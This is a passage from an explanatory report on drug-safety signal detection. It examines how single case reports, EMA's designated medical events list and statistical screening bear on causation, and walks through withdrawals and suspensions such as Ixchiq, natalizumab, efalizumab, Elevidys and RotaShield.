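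The evidence was stronger in earlier gene therapy for inherited immune deficiencies. *Engineering strategies to safely drive CAR T-cells into the future* reports that some patients developed leukaemia after the virus switched on known cancer genes. Several of them had an insertion near one of these genes, LMO2. If a virus were equally likely to land near any of 20,000 genes, the chance that a second patient's leukaemia had an insertion near the same gene as the first would be one in 20,000. Viruses insert more often in some parts of the genome, so the real chance is higher, but repeated insertions near a known cancer gene are still hard to attribute to chance. The CAR-T lymphomas with insertions in SSU72 and in another gene, PBX2, do not show that repetition.

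### Vaccine virus in the fluid around the brain

Ixchiq is a vaccine that contains live, weakened chikungunya virus. Chikungunya spreads through mosquito bites and causes fever and severe joint pain. In April 2025, during an epidemic on the French island of Réunion, health authorities began a vaccination campaign that gave priority to people aged 65 and over.

*Fatal Adverse Event After VLA1553 Chikungunya Vaccination in an Elderly Patient* (Mosnier, Jaffar-Bandjee and colleagues, 2025) describes an 84-year-old man who received the vaccine, Ixchiq, on 4 April. Three days later he had a mild fever and painful joints. He became confused, his kidneys failed, and he died on 18 April.

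The timing was suspicious, but a mosquito could have infected him in the same week. The island has about 870,000 people, and laboratories had confirmed more than 44,000 cases of chikungunya since the start of the year. A routine test would not have distinguished the vaccine virus from the epidemic one, so the hospital sequenced virus from his blood and cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain. Both samples matched the vaccine strain, including a deletion that its developers had made to weaken it, and neither contained the epidemic strain.

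Finding the vaccine virus in his blood proves little, because the virus in a live vaccine normally multiplies for a few days. If nine in ten healthy recipients would test positive at that stage, a positive test could multiply the odds that the vaccine caused an illness by at most about 1.1.

Virus in the cerebrospinal fluid is much stronger evidence. The needle might have carried some blood into the sample, but not nearly enough to explain the virus found there. The sample had 310 red cells per cubic millimetre, compared with about five million in blood, so blood made up only about one part in 16,000. Yet the test results suggest that the sample contained at least a fifth as much viral RNA as his plasma had two days earlier.

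The FDA (2025) called the death "directly attributable to the vaccine". Mosnier and colleagues more cautiously called a causal link plausible. Brain scans showed nothing unusual, and the team could not rule out a contribution from his failing kidneys. His doctors and family had also decided against a ventilator, which hastened his death. The sequencing proved only that vaccine virus had reached the fluid around his brain, but combined with his symptoms and the failure to find another cause, it makes a strong case that the virus killed him.

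*Type I IFN autoantibodies underlie chikungunya live-attenuated vaccine encephalitis* (Gervais, Bastard and colleagues, 2026) reports on this man and four other patients from Réunion. All five had the vaccine strain in their blood, but doctors found it in only this man's cerebrospinal fluid. One of the others, an 88-year-old with severe dementia, had caught chikungunya naturally two or three weeks before vaccination and was already in hospital when he was vaccinated. He died six days later, but the vaccine virus in his blood may well have played no part in his death.

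French investigators had similar difficulty linking two other deaths to the vaccine. In July 2025 they could not establish a link, according to *Chikungunya : nous publions les premiers résultats de l’enquête* (2025), a notice from the French medicines regulator, ANSM. By January 2026 they had concluded that they could not exclude one, according to ANSM's *Enquête nationale de pharmacovigilance relative aux vaccins contre le chikungunya* (2026). One of these two patients had vaccine virus in the blood, and nobody had tested the other for chikungunya. In a further case, a patient over 80 fell and lay on the floor for at least four hours. That patient tested positive for chikungunya, but nobody sequenced the virus, so the infection could have come from a mosquito bite.

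Gervais and colleagues also asked why so few recipients became seriously ill. The three patients with encephalitis (inflammation of the brain), but not the other two patients, had antibodies that blocked their own interferons, proteins that help the body control viruses. About 1.2% of people aged 80 to 85 have such antibodies at that strength, so the chance of finding them in three unrelated people of that age is about one in 560,000. The antibodies are probably not enough to cause encephalitis. Gervais and colleagues estimated that 10 to 20 vaccinated people over 65 on Réunion had similar antibodies, and most of those people evidently did not develop encephalitis.

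We can learn little about the size of a risk from one death, even a well-proven one. One death among the 6,418 people vaccinated on Réunion gives a 95% confidence interval for the true risk of about one in 250,000 to one in 1,200. Wider surveillance gives better figures for serious illness, though it includes many unproven cases. In *Surveillance for adverse events following use of live attenuated chikungunya vaccine*, Hills, Sutter and colleagues (2025) estimated 82 serious events per 100,000 American doses at age 65 and over, with a margin of error from 30 to 180. They could not definitively establish the cause of any of the six events behind that estimate. In *Post-licensure Safety of the Live-Attenuated Chikungunya Vaccine in Older Adults*, De Sá, Machado and colleagues (2026) calculated that at this rate the main trial, which gave the vaccine to 346 older people, had only about a 25%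 chance of including even one such event.

Regulators reached different decisions. The European Medicines Agency paused the vaccine's use in older people in May 2025 and lifted the pause in July, with stronger warnings. The FDA suspended the American licence in August. It counted 32 serious reports in its letter to the manufacturer, but only five included a positive test for the vaccine strain. The manufacturer, Valneva (2026), withdrew its American licence application the following January, and the MHRA announced in October that Britain had withdrawn its authorisation too (*IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine*, 2026). De Sá and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between Europe and the United States to differences in exposure. Most American travellers are unlikely to catch chikungunya, but for an older person living through an epidemic, the disease may be more dangerous than the vaccine.

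## What are designated medical events, and does listing them work?

For some illnesses, regulators start investigating after a single report, even when that report proves nothing by itself. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a list of these illnesses, which it calls designated medical events. According to EMA's *Signal management*, they are inherently serious conditions that medicines often cause. EMA leaves out conditions that are common in the general population and problems specific to one product. Heart attacks are too common to qualify, and mild rashes, though medicines often cause them, are not serious enough.

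The list had 62 terms when EMA published it in August 2016 and still had 62 in January 2023. Examples from the 2016 list include anaphylactic shock, blindness, liver failure, pancreatitis, pulmonary hypertension and ventricular fibrillation (Mezher, 2016, *EMA Releases List of Medical Events for Pharmacovigilance Monitoring*).

EMA also keeps a much longer list of important medical events, with 7,525 terms in January 2023. It includes all 62 designated events, but a condition only has to be serious to qualify. Every cancer is on it, for instance, although medicines cause few cancers. EMA's *Inclusion/exclusion criteria for the “Important Medical Events” list* (2020) describes the longer list as guidance for classifying and analysing reports.

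### Earlier lists

The idea is older than the European list. In 2003 the FDA proposed that companies send it every report of certain conditions within 15 days, even if the drug's label already mentioned them. Its list included aplastic anaemia, toxic epidermal necrolysis, acute liver failure and "sclerosing syndromes", a category that would have covered the peritonitis caused by practolol. The FDA never put that rule into force, but in staff guidance from 2024 it still tells reviewers to look out for serious events that are rare in the population and have a "high product-attributable risk". It names Stevens-Johnson syndrome (a milder form of toxic epidermal necrolysis), agranulocytosis and torsades de pointes (a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance).

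European researchers drew up a ranked list of medical events in 2009 for a project that searched electronic health records for drug reactions. *Data mining on electronic health record databases for signal detection in pharmacovigilance* explains that they expected too many false signals if they monitored every possible event. Two teams of experts therefore rated each event on five criteria, including whether it had led to drugs being withdrawn.

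A ranking suits the evidence better than a list, because the share of cases that medicines cause varies by degrees between events. *Torsadogenic Risk of Antipsychotics* ranks four kinds of heart event by how likely a drug is to be responsible. Torsades de pointes comes first, followed by the abnormal heart tracing that often precedes it, other dangerous rhythms of the lower heart chambers, and finally sudden cardiac death. Ventricular fibrillation belongs to the third group, but it is on EMA's list.

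### Why one report can justify a review

EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) gives a Bayesian reason for the list. Medicines cause most cases of some conditions, so when a report describes one of these conditions, the "prior probability of a causal relationship" with a medicine in that report is already high.

Suppose that medicines cause a share *f* of all cases of a condition, always within a month of the first dose. Suppose also that a share *e* of the remaining patients happened to start a medicine in the month before they fell ill. If a patient has the condition and recently started a medicine, the chance that a medicine caused it is

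*f* / [*f* + (1 − *f*)*e*]

If medicines cause 70% of cases of an illness, and 5% of patients whose illness has another cause had also just started a medicine, then there is a 98% chance that a patient who fell ill just after starting a medicine was harmed by it. If medicines cause only one case in 1,000, as might be true of a common illness, and the 5% stays the same, the chance falls to 2%.

The 98% is too high for a new drug. Toxic epidermal necrolysis often begins with fever and a sore throat, and people take medicines for these symptoms, so *e* could be 50% instead of 5%. A few well-known drugs may also cause most of the drug-induced cases. Suppose that they cause 60 of every 70 such cases, and that our patient took none of them. Among 100 patients with the disease, other medicines would then have caused ten cases, and up to 15 more patients would have started a medicine by coincidence.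 The chance that the new drug caused our patient's disease is then about 40%, or less if the patient started several drugs at once.

Even 40% is high for a single report. In the earlier calculation for an arbitrary drug and a very rare illness, one report raised the odds only to about 1 to 560, because there was no prior reason to think medicines caused the illness. Rarity alone is therefore not enough to put a disease on the list. A rare inherited disease would be unlikely to appear by coincidence in a patient on a new drug, but a doctor who saw such a case would have little reason to blame the drug.

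### Two reports about the same painkiller

Suppose Anna's hepatitis had got worse until her liver failed, and another user of the same painkiller developed appendicitis. Both doctors report their cases, and the reports reach EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions. Regulators receive regular summaries of the reports for each active substance, as often as monthly.

Liver failure is on the list, so the summary highlights Anna's case at once. Appendicitis is serious but common, so that report must usually wait for others. Candore (2016), in *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance*, sets out two conditions that an unlisted event has to meet. There must be at least three reports if the medicine is under additional monitoring, as many new ones are, and at least five otherwise. The event must also make up an unusually large part of the drug's reports. (Deaths from important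 medical events are an exception, and regulators see those highlighted too.)

The second condition uses the reporting odds ratio, which compares the odds that a report about this drug mentions appendicitis with the same odds for all other drugs. The lower end of its 95% confidence interval has to be above 1. Suppose the database holds 200 reports about the painkiller and a million about other medicines, of which 2,000 mention appendicitis. One report of appendicitis with the painkiller gives a ratio of 2.5, but the interval starts at 0.35, so it fails. With two reports, the interval starts at about 1.3, which is high enough, but two reports are still fewer than the minimum. With three, the ratio is 7.6, the interval starts at 2.4, and the summary highlights the pair.

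An assessor then reads the reports. In Anna's case, the assessor would check whether her doctors had ruled out other causes of hepatitis. If the evidence looks good enough, another regulator has to confirm the signal. *Signal management and risk minimization strategy* explains that this is either a lead member state or a rapporteur, a member of EMA's drug-safety committee responsible for that medicine. The full committee, the PRAC, then decides whether to ask the company for more data or a new study, change the product information, urgently restrict the drug or do nothing.

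Anna's report gets read sooner because her condition is on the list, but the listing doesn't show whether the painkiller harmed her. Even for blood disorders that medicines often cause, many published reports remain unconfirmed.

Some researchers use the list in a way that defeats part of its purpose. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a study of eye drops, scores signals from 0 to 10, based partly on whether the event is on one of EMA's lists. But it scores only events that have already passed a statistical test, so a single striking report would never be scored.

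### EMA's own test

EMA checked its screening rules against reactions that were already in medicines' official product information. Candore reports how many of these known reactions each rule would have found, and what share of the pairs it highlighted were known reactions:

| Rule for highlighting a drug and an event | Known reactions found | Highlighted pairs that were known reactions |
|---|---|---|
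| Statistical test, at least three reports | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| Statistical test, at least five reports | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| Event is on the list | 19.1% | 15.4% |
| Death from an important medical event | 40.9% | 5.4% |

The list found only about half as many reactions as the statistical tests, which is unsurprising with so few terms. But among pairs with listed events that had not passed the test with five reports, 14.2% were known reactions, almost the same share as among pairs that had passed. So the list worked as a safety net in this evaluation, and assessors would have wasted hardly more time on the extra pairs than on the statistical ones.

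Still, about 15% is far lower than we would expect if medicines usually caused these events. One reason is that EMA included some conditions because they were too serious to miss, even though medicines don't usually cause them. Pancreatitis, for example, is usually due to gallstones or alcohol. Another reason is that a report naming several suspected medicines creates several pairs, even if only one drug was responsible. Some of the remaining pairs may also be real reactions not yet listed in the product information, so 15% probably underestimates the share of pairs that are real reactions.

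EMA introduced the list together with changes to the statistical rules. Candore reports that these changes together cut the number of highlighted pairs from 134,396 to 74,707, while validated signals rose from three to seven. The fall in workload is large, but seven signals are too few to show that the new system detects more, and the figures do not separate the effect of the list from that of the other changes.

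### 4,520 signals compared

In 2024, researchers in Oxford and Uppsala published a much larger comparison. They collected signals that regulators, researchers and others around the world had announced between 1986 and 2020. After leaving out studies that only tested detection methods, they had 4,520 signals, of which 919 concerned an event on EMA's list. They looked up the reports behind each signal in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, as it stood the year before the announcement.

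Each report in VigiBase has a completeness score. The score starts at 1 and falls for each missing detail, such as the patient's age or sex, the dose, the outcome, or the time between taking the drug and becoming ill.

| Median | Listed events | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| Reports behind each signal | 15 | 20 |
| Average completeness of those reports | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Years from first report to announcement, completeness above 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
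| Years, completeness 0.47 to 0.80 | 9 | 8 |
| Years, completeness 0.46 or less | 10 | 10 |

Signals for listed events had somewhat fewer and better reports than signals for unlisted events, but the two groups overlapped heavily. A randomly chosen listed signal had a 56% chance of having fewer reports than a randomly chosen unlisted one, where 50% would mean no difference. The median time from the first report to the announcement was nine or ten years in both groups.

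The median number of reports behind a signal of a listed event was 15, five times the customary minimum of three. The researchers had expected some of these signals to need very few reports, perhaps only one if it proved causation in that patient. They concluded that the list may not be having its intended effect, and suggested that more complete reports could help detect signals sooner.

Their data are a poor test of the list, because EMA didn't publish it until August 2016, after most of those 35 years had passed, and many of the signals came from outside Europe. The study shows that people did not announce signals of these conditions any faster than others, but it can't show what would have happened without the list. Testing that would require comparing the years before and after the list was introduced. The researchers instead compared 1986–2005 with 2006–2020, and found that the median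 delay rose from five years to nine for listed events and from four to ten for the others. The list can hardly explain the smaller increase for listed events, since most of the second period also came before 2016.

The median of 15 may also exaggerate how many reports people needed to spot a signal. It counts every relevant report in the global database, but whoever announced the signal may have seen only a few national cases. The study included only announced signals, so it would miss successes where the list led assessors to read a report and dismiss it because the patient's notes showed a virus that could explain the event.

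The difference between two years and nine or ten is the study's most striking result, but it could be partly an artefact. If two thorough reports lead to a signal within two years, their average completeness can easily exceed 0.80. If the signal takes ten years, dozens of less complete reports may arrive and pull the average down towards 0.46, the figure for the whole database. The delay would then explain the low scores, rather than the reverse. Better reports probably do help, since an assessor can't rule out viral hepatitis if nobody mentions a test for it. But the score measures only whether a report includes the standard items, not whether they answer the medical question, so Anna's doctor could get a perfect score without mentioning that test.

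### What happened to the signals of 2025

These rules have to filter a large number of reports. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database received 1,765,581 reports in 2025 about medicines already on sale, including follow-ups on earlier cases. EMA's staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail. Of these signals, about 68% came from screening the database and 27% from the scientific literature.

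They closed 894 of the 1,201, kept 99 under observation and were still working on 175 at the end of the year. Only 33 reached the PRAC, which also assessed 27 signals from national regulators. Of these 60 signals, 26 led to changes in the product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, 21 were still under assessment and one led to a formal review of the chikungunya vaccine.

Some of the 60 signals concerned the kind of event regulators made these lists for, such as anaphylactic reactions to a cancer drug. Many did not, including nightmares with a dementia drug, appendicitis with the antipsychotic clozapine, and eyelash growth with another cancer drug. The appendicitis and eyelash signals both led to changes in the product information.

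EMA does not say how many of the 1,201 potential signals involved designated medical events, or how long its staff took to reach them after the first report. Those two figures, for the years before and after 2016, would test the list much better than the worldwide comparison does.

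## How often are drugs withdrawn on case reports alone?

For most drugs withdrawn because of harm, case reports were the best evidence available at the time. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, covered prescription medicines that left the market in at least one country, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. For 330 of the 462, or 71%, they classed the best available evidence as case reports. Another 12% had only animal studies or other reasoning from mechanism.

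The 71% is a little too high. The team used the Oxford levels of evidence, in which level 4 covers case-control studies as well as case series, so some of the 330 drugs may have had a study with a proper comparison group. An earlier survey by the same team, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), counted the two kinds of evidence separately for 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Case reports were the evidence for 79 drugs and case-control studies for only three. If the proportion were the same here, case-control studies would account for about 12 of the 330 drugs, and the 71% would fall to 69%. The correction could be larger for slow harms such as cancer, which doctors can seldom trace to a drug without a comparison group.

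More importantly, the survey recorded the best evidence that existed before each withdrawal, which may not be the evidence that prompted it. For example, case reports ended the use of practolol even though a large randomised trial was available. Companies may also drop a drug for commercial reasons. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counted 166 drugs removed from the American market since 1955. The FDA withdrew 78, and the manufacturers discontinued the other 88, often without giving an exact reason.

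Reliance on case reports has declined, as the counts in the 2016 survey show:

| Decade of launch | Withdrawn products | Best evidence was level 4 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 68 | 58 | 85% |
| 1960s | 88 | 65 | 74% |
| 1970s | 77 | 54 | 70% |
| 1980s | 50 | 34 | 68% |
| 1990s | 45 | 27 | 60% |
| 2000–2008 | 26 | 9 | 35% |

The paper gives 64% for the 1990s, but 27 out of 45 is 60%. The decades are when each drug was launched, so a drug counted under the 1950s may have been withdrawn in the 1980s. The last figure is based on only 26 products, and its margin of error runs from about 19% to 54%. Even the top of that range is well below the figure for the 1950s.

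### What "alone" means in Europe

European surveys come closer to an answer, because they list every kind of evidence behind each decision. In *An investigation into drug products withdrawn from the EU market*, McNaughton, Huet and Shakir (2014) found 19 drugs that were withdrawn across the EU for safety reasons between 2002 and 2011. Case reports supported 18 of the decisions. Twelve of the 19 were supported by a controlled study or meta-analysis, and the other seven (37%) were not. Sitaxentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, was withdrawn after two patients died of liver injury.

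Lane, Lynn and Shakir (2018), in *Investigation assessing the publicly available evidence supporting postmarketing withdrawals, revocations and suspensions*, examined 18 European decisions from July 2012 to the end of 2016. Case reports supported 17 of them, but only one rested on case reports alone. That decision concerned a codeine cough medicine in Germany and followed fatal medication errors. It was already known that too much codeine can stop a person breathing. Lane and colleagues compare their result with two earlier surveys, in which case reports were the only evidence for 57% of French withdrawals from 1998 to 2004 and 20% of withdrawals in four regions from 2010 to 2012.

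The decline is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. Both European teams counted studies published up to a year after the decision, which the regulator may never have seen. Half of the drugs in the later survey had also been on sale for more than 36 years, which gave researchers plenty of time to study them. Still, regulators themselves cited randomised trials in 12 of those 18 decisions.

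None of these surveys shows how often a worrying set of case reports leads to a withdrawal, because they all start with drugs that were withdrawn. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* reports that only about 5–7% of drugs that are the subject of a safety alert are withdrawn. Most of the others stay on sale with new warnings or restrictions.

### Slow decisions and divided countries

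Half of the 462 products were not withdrawn in any country until at least six years after the first report of the harm. For drugs launched after 1960, the median delay was three years. Reports of deaths did not always lead to faster withdrawal. Of 81 drugs launched after 1950 and later withdrawn because of deaths, 38 had not been withdrawn in any country more than two years after the first reported death.

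Some of that delay was avoidable, but the researchers searched for the first report after the harm was already known. When that report was published, it may have been no more convincing than the one on Anna.

Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 (39%) were withdrawn in just one country. These figures may overstate how much countries disagreed about the evidence, because the team did not know where each product had been sold, and some may never have been available anywhere else. Metamizole is a clearer example of disagreement. This painkiller can destroy a patient's white blood cells, and the first recorded death was in 1952. Sweden withdrew it in 1974, allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale throughout.

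### Causing harm and doing more harm than good

Withdrawing a drug involves judging both whether it causes harm and whether its benefits justify the risk. The antipsychotic clozapine can also destroy white blood cells, and nobody seriously doubts this. But doctors can catch the problem early with regular blood tests, and clozapine helps some patients whom other drugs do not. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson judged clozapine's withdrawal unjustified for this kind of reason in a third survey, *Post-marketing regulation of medicines withdrawn from the market because of drug-attributed deaths*.

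They considered 80 of the 83 withdrawals in that survey justified. They used a method for deciding what a regulator should do on the assumption that the drug caused the harm, so this finding is not evidence that the 80 drugs did cause harm. Their separate evidence on causation is that researchers had studied the suspected link for 57 of the 83 drugs and found an association for 52 of them, typically three years after the withdrawal. That is 91% of the drugs studied but only 63% of all 83, and journals may have been more likely to publish studies that found a link.

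So regulators usually acted first and learned later whether they had been right. Whether that was reasonable depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a study that would settle the matter takes a year. Let *p* be the probability that the drug causes the harm, *H* the harm it would do in that year if it does, and *B* the benefit patients would lose by switching to the next best treatment. Suspending the drug costs *B* whether or not the suspicion is correct. Leaving it on sale costs *H* with probability *p*. Suspension is therefore better when

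*p* > *B* / *H*

Suppose Anna's painkiller has 600,000 users a year and is suspected of killing one in 20,000 of them through liver failure, which would be 30 deaths. Other painkillers work nearly as well, so suppose that switching everyone for a year does as much damage as three deaths. The regulator should then act once the probability that the drug is causing these deaths exceeds 10%. If it suspends ten such drugs, each with a 20% chance of being that harmful, it will be wrong about eight of them on average. But the ten suspensions will prevent about 60 deaths and do as much damage as 30.

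If the drug instead saved 100 more lives a year than its best alternative, *B* would exceed *H*, and the regulator should leave it on sale even with proof that it caused the 30 deaths.

The formula assumes that a wrongly suspended drug comes back after the year, but drugs rarely return. Only four of the 83 products returned to the country that first withdrew them. A company has little reason to pay for a study of a drug it can no longer sell, so a mistaken withdrawal can permanently deprive patients of the drug's benefit. Regulators therefore have reason to pair a suspension with a plan to study the drug further, and to ask for stronger evidence before removing it permanently.

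### Benoxaprofen, 1982

Eli Lilly sold benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, as Opren in Britain from 1980 and as Oraflex in the United States from spring 1982. That May, doctors in Belfast described elderly patients who had died with jaundice after taking it. In early August the British authorities suspended its licence, and Lilly withdrew it worldwide. Several hundred thousand people in Britain had taken the drug, and the Committee on Safety of Medicines had received more than 3,500 reports of suspected reactions, including 61 deaths.

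The 61 deaths are weak evidence by themselves, because far more deaths than that would have occurred anyway among so many people with arthritis in that time. The way some of these patients died was stronger evidence. Their livers failed, often together with their kidneys, and there was no other obvious cause. Researchers also found that old people eliminated benoxaprofen much more slowly than young adults, so ordinary doses could build up in their bodies.

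A lower dose for the elderly might have prevented many of the deaths, and Onakpoya and colleagues thought that letting informed patients decide would have been as defensible as a ban. But doctors had many similar painkillers to choose from, so *B* was small. The British reports were also slow to reach the people who needed them, and in 1985 Lilly pleaded guilty to failing to tell the FDA about deaths abroad.

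### Natalizumab, 2005

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, keeps white blood cells from entering the brain, where they cause damage in multiple sclerosis. The FDA approved it in November 2004. According to the FDA's *Natalizumab (Tysabri) for Multiple Sclerosis* (2006), patients on the drug had 0.25 relapses a year in the main trial, compared with 0.74 on placebo. That 66% reduction was about twice what the older drugs had achieved.

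On 18 February 2005, Biogen Idec, the manufacturer of natalizumab (Tysabri), told the FDA about two trial patients with progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), one of whom had died. In PML, a virus that most people carry harmlessly attacks the brain, almost always in someone with a weakened immune system. Ten days later the company suspended sales, with the FDA's agreement. The FDA said in its *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* that it did not know whether the drug caused PML.

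The two cases were already unlikely to be a coincidence. More than 8,000 people had received natalizumab. Even if all of them had taken it for two years, and one in a million people with multiple sclerosis developed PML each year, we would expect only 0.016 cases. The chance of two or more would be about one in 8,000. But both patients had also been taking interferon, another multiple sclerosis drug. The FDA searched its database and found no PML among people on interferon, so interferon alone was an unlikely cause, but the combination of the two drugs could still have been responsible.

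Nobody knew the size of the risk either. Both patients had taken the drug for more than two years, and only about 1,100 people had done so, which suggests a risk nearer one in 550. Counting all 8,000 people who had taken the drug gives one in 4,000, but most of them had received only a few doses. Other patients might have had unnoticed early infections, which another dose could have made worse. A pause would let the company look for these infections, and most patients could take an older drug in the meantime.

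The search found one more case, in a man with Crohn's disease whose doctors had mistaken the infection for a brain tumour. He had not taken interferon, but he had taken other drugs that affect the immune system. Relias Media's *Natalizumab in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* reports that an expert panel reviewed 3,116 treated patients. Three cases among them is about one in 1,000.

The evidence against natalizumab was stronger in March 2006 than when sales stopped, but the FDA's advisers voted unanimously that month to bring it back. If 1,000 people had taken natalizumab instead of an older drug for about 18 months, the typical length of treatment in the review, they would have had roughly 400 fewer relapses and one more case of PML. This is only a rough estimate because it compares results from different trials. The FDA allowed sales again in June, mainly for patients whom other drugs had not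 helped. It acknowledged that more people would die, according to FDAnews (2006).

The agency required every American patient to register and to answer a checklist before each infusion. Jones and Katz, in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, credit this follow-up with showing that the risk rises after two years of treatment and in people who have previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. The estimate of one in 1,000 turned out to be too low. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 566 confirmed cases by June 2015, or about four per 1,000 patients.

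A blood test for antibodies to the virus can now identify many of the people at risk. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* puts the risk at 0.07 per 1,000 for patients without the antibodies. For patients with them, it is 17 per 1,000 over six years, or 27 if they have also taken immunosuppressants. If the company had withdrawn natalizumab permanently in 2005, nobody would have learned how to use it more safely.

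### Efalizumab, 2009

Efalizumab (Raptiva), a psoriasis drug, hindered the movement of white blood cells, as natalizumab does. By February 2009, doctors had confirmed PML in three patients and suspected it in a fourth, out of about 46,000 people treated worldwide. All four had taken the drug for more than three years. On the assumptions used for natalizumab, the chance of three or more coincidental cases is again about one in 8,000. The natalizumab cases had made it more plausible that a drug of this kind could cause PML, and the efalizumab patients were not taking other immunosuppressants that might have explained the infection.

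The European Medicines Agency recommended suspending efalizumab that month. The manufacturer, Genentech, withdrew it in the United States between April and June, and it never returned to the market. The evidence on causation was at least as good as for natalizumab in 2005, but the benefit was much smaller. Psoriasis can be miserable, but it rarely disables people as multiple sclerosis does, and patients had several other treatments. The European regulators called the drug's benefits modest and also worried about other serious infections. Since hardly anyone took efalizumab afterwards, researchers could not measure its risk as precisely as natalizumab's.

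### Elevidys, 2025

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. A single infusion of a modified virus delivers a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack. In March 2025 its manufacturer, Sarepta, announced that a teenage boy had died of acute liver failure after treatment, and in June it announced a second such death. Neither boy had been able to walk. Roughly 900 patients had received Elevidys, including about 140 who could not walk.

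Hardly anyone disputed that the therapy had caused the deaths. Liver failure is very rare in teenagers, and doctors already knew that gene therapies of this type could inflame the liver. A man in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same virus, also died of liver failure. The size of the risk was much less certain. Two deaths among 140 patients is one in 70, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 580 to one in 20. None of the 760 or so patients who could walk died this way, but by the rule of three their risk could still be as high as one in 250.

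The benefit was uncertain too. In a placebo-controlled trial of boys who could walk, Elevidys had missed its main goal of improving a movement score after a year. For those who could not walk, the FDA had based its approval mainly on the amount of the shortened protein in their muscles, without proof that the protein helped them.

In June, Sarepta stopped supplying the therapy to patients who could not walk. In July, the FDA asked it to stop all shipments, and the company refused at first but agreed within days. A week later, the agency let treatment resume for boys who could walk, after concluding that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to the therapy. In November, the FDA restricted Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk, and added its most prominent type of warning, for liver failure.

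A patient can stop taking natalizumab after a warning, but an infusion of Elevidys is irreversible, so a short pause in giving it is more attractive while doctors find out who is at risk. However, a boy with Duchenne loses muscle while he waits, and he may not regain it even if the therapy works.

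## What if the illness also occurs without the vaccine?

Liver failure is so rare in teenagers that two deaths made a strong case against Elevidys. Vaccine injuries are often harder to recognise, because health services may vaccinate millions of people within a few months, and many of them will then fall ill by coincidence. In 1999 RotaShield, a new vaccine for infants, was causing a bowel disorder, but American officials found no more cases after vaccination than they would have expected without the vaccine.

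### Fifteen reports

The RotaShield vaccine protected against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the virus killed about 20 children a year in the United States and 600,000 worldwide. Infants swallowed three doses of the vaccine, which contained live virus. The FDA licensed it in August 1998.

The suspected harm was intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next and blocks it. Doctors can often push the bowel back with an enema of air or fluid, but some infants need surgery. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates that, without the vaccine, one child in 2,000 to 3,000 develops it before their first birthday, usually for no known reason.

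In trials before the licence, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. This was very weak evidence. More than two-thirds of the infants received the vaccine, so even if it were harmless, at least five of the six cases would be in the vaccinated group about 39% of the time. But the manufacturer listed intussusception on the label as a possible reaction, and officials asked doctors to report it. So anyone who counted the later reports was testing an existing suspicion, rather than picking out the most striking of thousands of possible pairs of drug and illness.

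By 7 July 1999 the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports. The manufacturer estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses by the start of June. Before the vaccine was available, New York hospitals had admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 each year. The number of coincidental cases in the week after a dose should therefore have been about

1,500,000 × 51/100,000 × 1/52 ≈ 15

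CDC estimated that coincidence alone would produce 14 to 16 cases of intussusception within a week of a dose among infants vaccinated before June. The reporting system had slightly fewer, with 11 reports.

That comparison would be reassuring only if doctors had reported every case. If they reported half, about seven reports would be expected by coincidence, and the chance of 11 or more would be roughly 12%. They may have reported far fewer. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* notes that the system had received only four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the previous eight years. About four million American infants a year were vaccinated on at least three occasions, so more than 900 must have developed intussusception within a week of vaccination by coincidence over those eight years. If doctors had been equally unlikely to report coincidences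 after RotaShield, even one report would have been surprising. But the RotaShield label mentioned intussusception, so they were probably more alert to it. Nobody knew how many reports to expect, so the count alone could not show whether RotaShield was causing intussusception.

### Days three to five

The timing of the 15 cases was more informative:

| Days from vaccination to first symptoms | Infants |
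|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 14, 29 and 59 | 1 each |

Doctors are more likely to report an illness that comes soon after a vaccine, which could explain why there were so few reports from later weeks. But this bias should also have produced reports from the first two days, and there were none. If the 12 first-week cases were coincidences, equally likely to begin on any of the seven days, the chance that at least 11 would fall within the same three-day stretch is at most about one in 300. A delay of a few days also made biological sense, because the vaccine virus needed time to multiply in the gut.

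Early controlled data pointed the same way. Investigators in Minnesota and at Kaiser, a health plan in California, looked for every infant treated in hospital for intussusception, so they did not depend on doctors to suspect the vaccine. In Minnesota, three infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, compared with about 0.5 expected from the background rate. At Kaiser there was one, compared with about 0.14 expected. Neither result was conclusive, but at the background rate, the chance of four or more cases in the two places together was about one in 200. Both results suggested a rate of around 300 per 100,000 infants a year in the week after a dose, about six times the rate in New York.

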